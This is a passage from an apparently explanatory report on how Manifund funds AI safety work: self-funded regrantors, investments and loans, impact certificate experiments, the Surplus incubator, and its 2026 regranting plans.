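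One winner, Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors Policy, received $65,000 for policy work in Australia. Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, had already given him $10,000 in 2023. Alexander credited a recommendation from one of his own earlier grantees and didn't mention Becker.

Alexander kept Manifund on for later rounds. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. Alexander and his evaluators reviewed these applications, whereas Manifund's open call in 2023 had overwhelmed its small staff with 150 proposals. Handling payments therefore lets Manifund process far more money without judging more projects, though it also gives Manifund less claim to credit for what they achieve.

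By spring 2024 Manifund was also discussing formal fiscal sponsorship with the magazine Asterisk, the campaign group PauseAI and Sage, which produces AI Digest. It was already informally sponsoring many projects on its site.

### Donors who choose for themselves

For 2026, Manifund added self-funded regrantors, who each bring at least $50,000 of their own money and decide where it goes. Manifund gets the grant agreements signed, acts as fiscal sponsor and transfers the money. Two years earlier, it had listed a similar idea, a "Manifund DAF" (donor-advised fund), for independent donors giving roughly $10,000 to $500,000.

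The offer especially suits people at AI companies. According to Manifund, many of its best regrantors have been employees of these companies, who had good judgement about research but no large sums to give. That changed in autumn 2026, when Anthropic went public. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

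Most employees will have much less money than a co-founder, and too little time to set up a foundation. Through Manifund, someone with $200,000 in a donor-advised fund could give $15,000 each to three young researchers without asking them to find a fiscal sponsor. Manifund wants these employees to fund part of their own regranting budgets, with other donors presumably covering the rest.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI, piloted self-funded regranting. He messaged his friend Austin Chen for help with the logistics of small grants and launched his program the same day. Every grant is $10,000, and applications are always open. Gao asked for ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate over and said he was tired of the language of academic grant proposals. His stated rule was "ruling thinkers in not out", meaning that one very good idea outweighs several bad ones.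 Because the grants are small and fixed in size, he can accept being wrong fairly often.

Manifund says Gao had made ten of these grants by July 2026, mostly for technical AI safety. The pilot shows that an interested donor can start giving within a day and distribute $100,000 in small grants, but it is too early to know whether he chose well.

### When the donor is also the regrantor

Manifund has much less control over self-funded regrantors than over the ones it picks itself. It asks applicants what they would like to fund and is most interested in people whose networks it doesn't already cover, but the main requirement is having $50,000. Manifund can increase an ordinary regrantor's budget after good grants or decline to renew it after bad ones, but a self-funded regrantor with poor judgement can keep making grants as long as their money lasts, unless Manifund vetoes them.

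Self-funded regrantors, on the other hand, put nobody else's donation at risk. There is also no anonymous donor, as there was with D in 2023, because the person who signs the write-up is the person who paid. But regrantors may be less careful with their own money than with other people's. Becker was more careful with his regrants than with his own donations, partly because his peers were watching, and public write-ups at least preserve that pressure.

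Employees of AI companies also have an interest in what AI safety researchers find. In 2023 two Anthropic employees, Tristan Hume and Evan Hubinger, backed training and research that Anthropic could use. Someone whose savings are mostly Anthropic shares also has a financial reason to prefer such projects to campaigns for a halt to AI development. Manifund's disclosure rules cover a regrantor's ties to the recipient, so regrantors wouldn't necessarily have to disclose this interest.

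The shares could also collapse in value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who already fund much of the field, are heavily exposed to AI as well. A crash could then shrink the self-funded regrantors' budgets while the older funders were also cutting back. Another person thought this might not matter much, since money for AI safety may be worth less if AI progress stalls.

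Manifund also now competes for these donors with Lightcone Commons, a new platform run by the organisation behind LessWrong. *The commons without the tragedy* describes how funders on the platform see evaluators' recommendations, split the cost of projects they agree on and commit no money in advance. This arrangement directly addresses funder chicken, which Manifund's regrantors have had to settle among themselves. Manifund offers more freedom to act alone, and its recruiting list mostly leaves out people who are already evaluators for Lightcone Commons.

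A self-funded regrantor would probably have given the money to charity anyway. Manifund makes some grants possible that the donor could not easily have made, and speeds up others. It would therefore be misleading to equate $5 million moved this way with $5 million that Manifund raised for regrantors who had no money of their own to give.

### Loans, shares and purchases

Most donor-advised funds give only to established charities. Manifund will also put charitable money into companies, and for them it prefers investments or loans to grants, especially for sums of $100,000 or more. It argues that they encourage discipline about spending and give credit to the people who backed a success. Its three main examples come from Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF):

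| Recipient | What it does | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Equistamp | Tests and evaluates AI models | $400,000 investment |
| Seldon | Supports startups in AI security | $350,000 investment |
| Ink & Switch | Researches new kinds of software | $400,000 loan |

Together these come to $1.15 million, more than half of what all the regrantors gave in the 2025 cycle.

If a company repays a loan or someone buys its shares, Manifund generally credits the proceeds to the regrantor's account on the site. The regrantor can give the money away again but can't keep it. A $400,000 loan that the borrower repays can therefore fund another $400,000 of work, unlike a grant. If the borrower fails, the loan in effect becomes a grant. Ink & Switch wanted the loan to smooth out its cash flow, and one of its staff said it would let the team stop juggling bills and concentrate on their work.

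The Seldon deal uses a SAFE, a simple agreement for future equity. The investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next raises money at an agreed price. Seldon invests in the startups it trains, so the charitable money is two steps away from the work it is meant to support. Seldon Labs planned to take five to ten teams through its second program in early 2026. One risk it lists is that some of them will drift away from safety.

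Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asked on the project's page what difference Seldon had made to its first group of companies, which had raised more than $10 million between them. Seldon's co-founder Esben Kran replied that Seldon had kept out a predatory investor, helped the companies register as public benefit corporations and introduced people they later hired. He also credited it with at least $565,000 of direct investment that would not have happened without it, about a twentieth of the total they raised. An outsider can't easily check the value of the other help, though the companies presumably appreciate it.

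With a purchase agreement, the funder promises to buy a specific piece of work and pays once it is done. Manifund's example is a $10,000 agreement to buy three long essays from a magazine called The New Critic. The buyer avoids the risk of funding a grantee who produces little, but the seller has to cover the costs in the meantime. This would not have helped someone like Robert Long, who needed five weeks' pay before he had results to sell.

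### From impact certificates to ordinary companies

These deals use shares and contracts to do what Manifund originally hoped to do with impact certificates. Manifund ran three more certificate programs in the winter of 2023–24, and none went as it had hoped.

The largest was for projects that Alexander had turned down. Investors could buy shares in them, and five funders, including SFF and the LTFF, agreed to consider rewarding the successful ones in 2025. The funders would assess a finished project as if it were a new proposal that was certain to succeed. Investors put about $50,000 into twelve projects valued at about $200,000 in total, so they owned roughly a quarter. For investors to get their money back, the funders would have had to award about $200,000 in prizes. Any profit had to go to charity.

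Few investors turned up. Alexander had already funded the projects that were obviously good, and the remaining ones were hard to compare. To encourage more investing, Manifund gave 24 people $500 each to invest. The individual donor Anton Makiievskyi paid for this and added $5,000 for one participant whose comments had impressed him. The $17,000 total equaled about a third of the money invested in the whole market. Participants rated the experience 3.8 out of 5 on average, though some found the certificates very confusing and others disliked being asked to seek a profit. They seem to have enjoyed being small-scale regrantors more than investors.

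The other two programs were smaller. One paid $16,000 to twelve projects for users of Manifold, the prediction site. The best of them had received nothing from investors beforehand, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. The other, an essay contest with ChinaTalk, had $6,000 in prizes and attracted no investors.

Chen has since accepted that small trials failed to prove the value of impact markets. He thinks the complications outweigh the benefits at that scale, because few people have the time and skill to assess projects as an angel investor would. In 2026 he proposed a session on the subject at a conference whose speakers included Paul Christiano, one of the idea's originators, but nobody signed up. He still considers impact markets the best method known for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale, though he now bases that belief on how well markets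 work in the technology industry, since his own experiments don't support it.

He thinks founders who want to do good should start ordinary companies. Small funders can buy shares early, and large ones can later pay for good work or invest at a higher price. But charities do much of the best AI safety work, and they have no shares to sell. Manifund has begun calculating what early donors to these charities would have earned if shares had existed, as it did for Timaeus.

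Manifund is also creating companies of its own choosing. In June 2026 it launched Surplus, an incubator for software startups, with Mox, a San Francisco workspace built by Manifund's team. According to Chen's launch post, *Surplus* (2026), the program offers about ten founders $100,000 each and twelve weeks of office space, advice and companionship. The post suggests building tools for checking facts or settling disputes, websites that explain AI to the public, and platforms for jobs or funding. By July, Chen had raised $1.5 million and interviewed 20 founders. The program was due to end on 16 October with presentations to investors and philanthropists.

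Surplus invests through SAFEs with a valuation cap of $2 million, so $100,000 buys at least 5% of a company before later investors dilute it. If Surplus made twenty such investments and nineteen became worthless, a 5% stake in the remaining company would have to be worth $2 million for investors to break even, which would require a company valuation of $40 million.

Chen says he may give a grant to founders who insist on a non-profit, but warns that he will try to talk them out of it. A commenter pointed out that about half of his examples of good projects were non-profits or charitable arms of companies. Chen favors companies partly because he expects charities to soon have enormous sums from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation, which they can spend on services. But a company that sells only to charities still depends on donations. It may be better run than a charity, but a crash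 in AI shares would hurt both.

### The 2026 regranting plan

In spring 2024, Manifund said it was allocating about $1.6 million to six regrantors: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd and Neel Nanda. Its later totals imply only about $1.3 million for that year, so some of the money may never have arrived. Manifund plans to expand regranting in 2026. It is seeking at least $2 million and aiming for $5 million, which would pay for 35 regrantors.

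Manifund has also published a list of 34 people it would like to appoint as regrantors, 15 of whom have been regrantors before. Six are listed as employees of AI companies, who might fund part of their own budgets. Five are in policy and advocacy, which earlier groups of regrantors had mostly neglected, and only one, a college student on leave, is listed for having an unusual network. When Manifund published the list, many had agreed and others had not yet answered.

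The two announcements describe different uses for $2 million. Under the fundraising plan, 10 to 15 people would get $100,000 each, with more for those who make good grants. In the list, Manifund says it would like to use the same money to give everyone listed $50,000, which comes to $1.7 million. The difference matters because Becker had found $50,000 too little to help start an organisation. Giving smaller budgets to more people makes more sense if Manifund mainly wants to discover good regrantors than if it thinks it already knows who they are.

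In the meantime, three regrantors, Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, are the first reviewers for grantmaking.ai, the $1 million round that Makiievskyi helps to run. The round offers AI safety projects between $5,000 and $50,000 each. Its Manifund account lists $239,650 in offers waiting to be paid, including $30,000 for using hardware sensors to identify what AI chips are doing and $19,650 for a public monitor of China's register of AI models. Another $202,550 was still unallocated.

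By early December 2026, Manifund appeared not to have announced how much it had raised for its own program or whom it had appointed. Its dashboard shows no 2026 cycle, and the latest grants listed there date from June. But money seems to have been moving anyway. In late November Manifund put the total given through regrantors at $5.64 million, about half a million dollars more than the dashboard's figure. Becker, who had given away his last $50,000 in April, had $99,164 in his account by late 2026, very close to the $100,000 starting budget in the smaller version of the plan. Manifund may therefore have begun funding regrantors before announcing them, although a single donor could also have given Becker the money.
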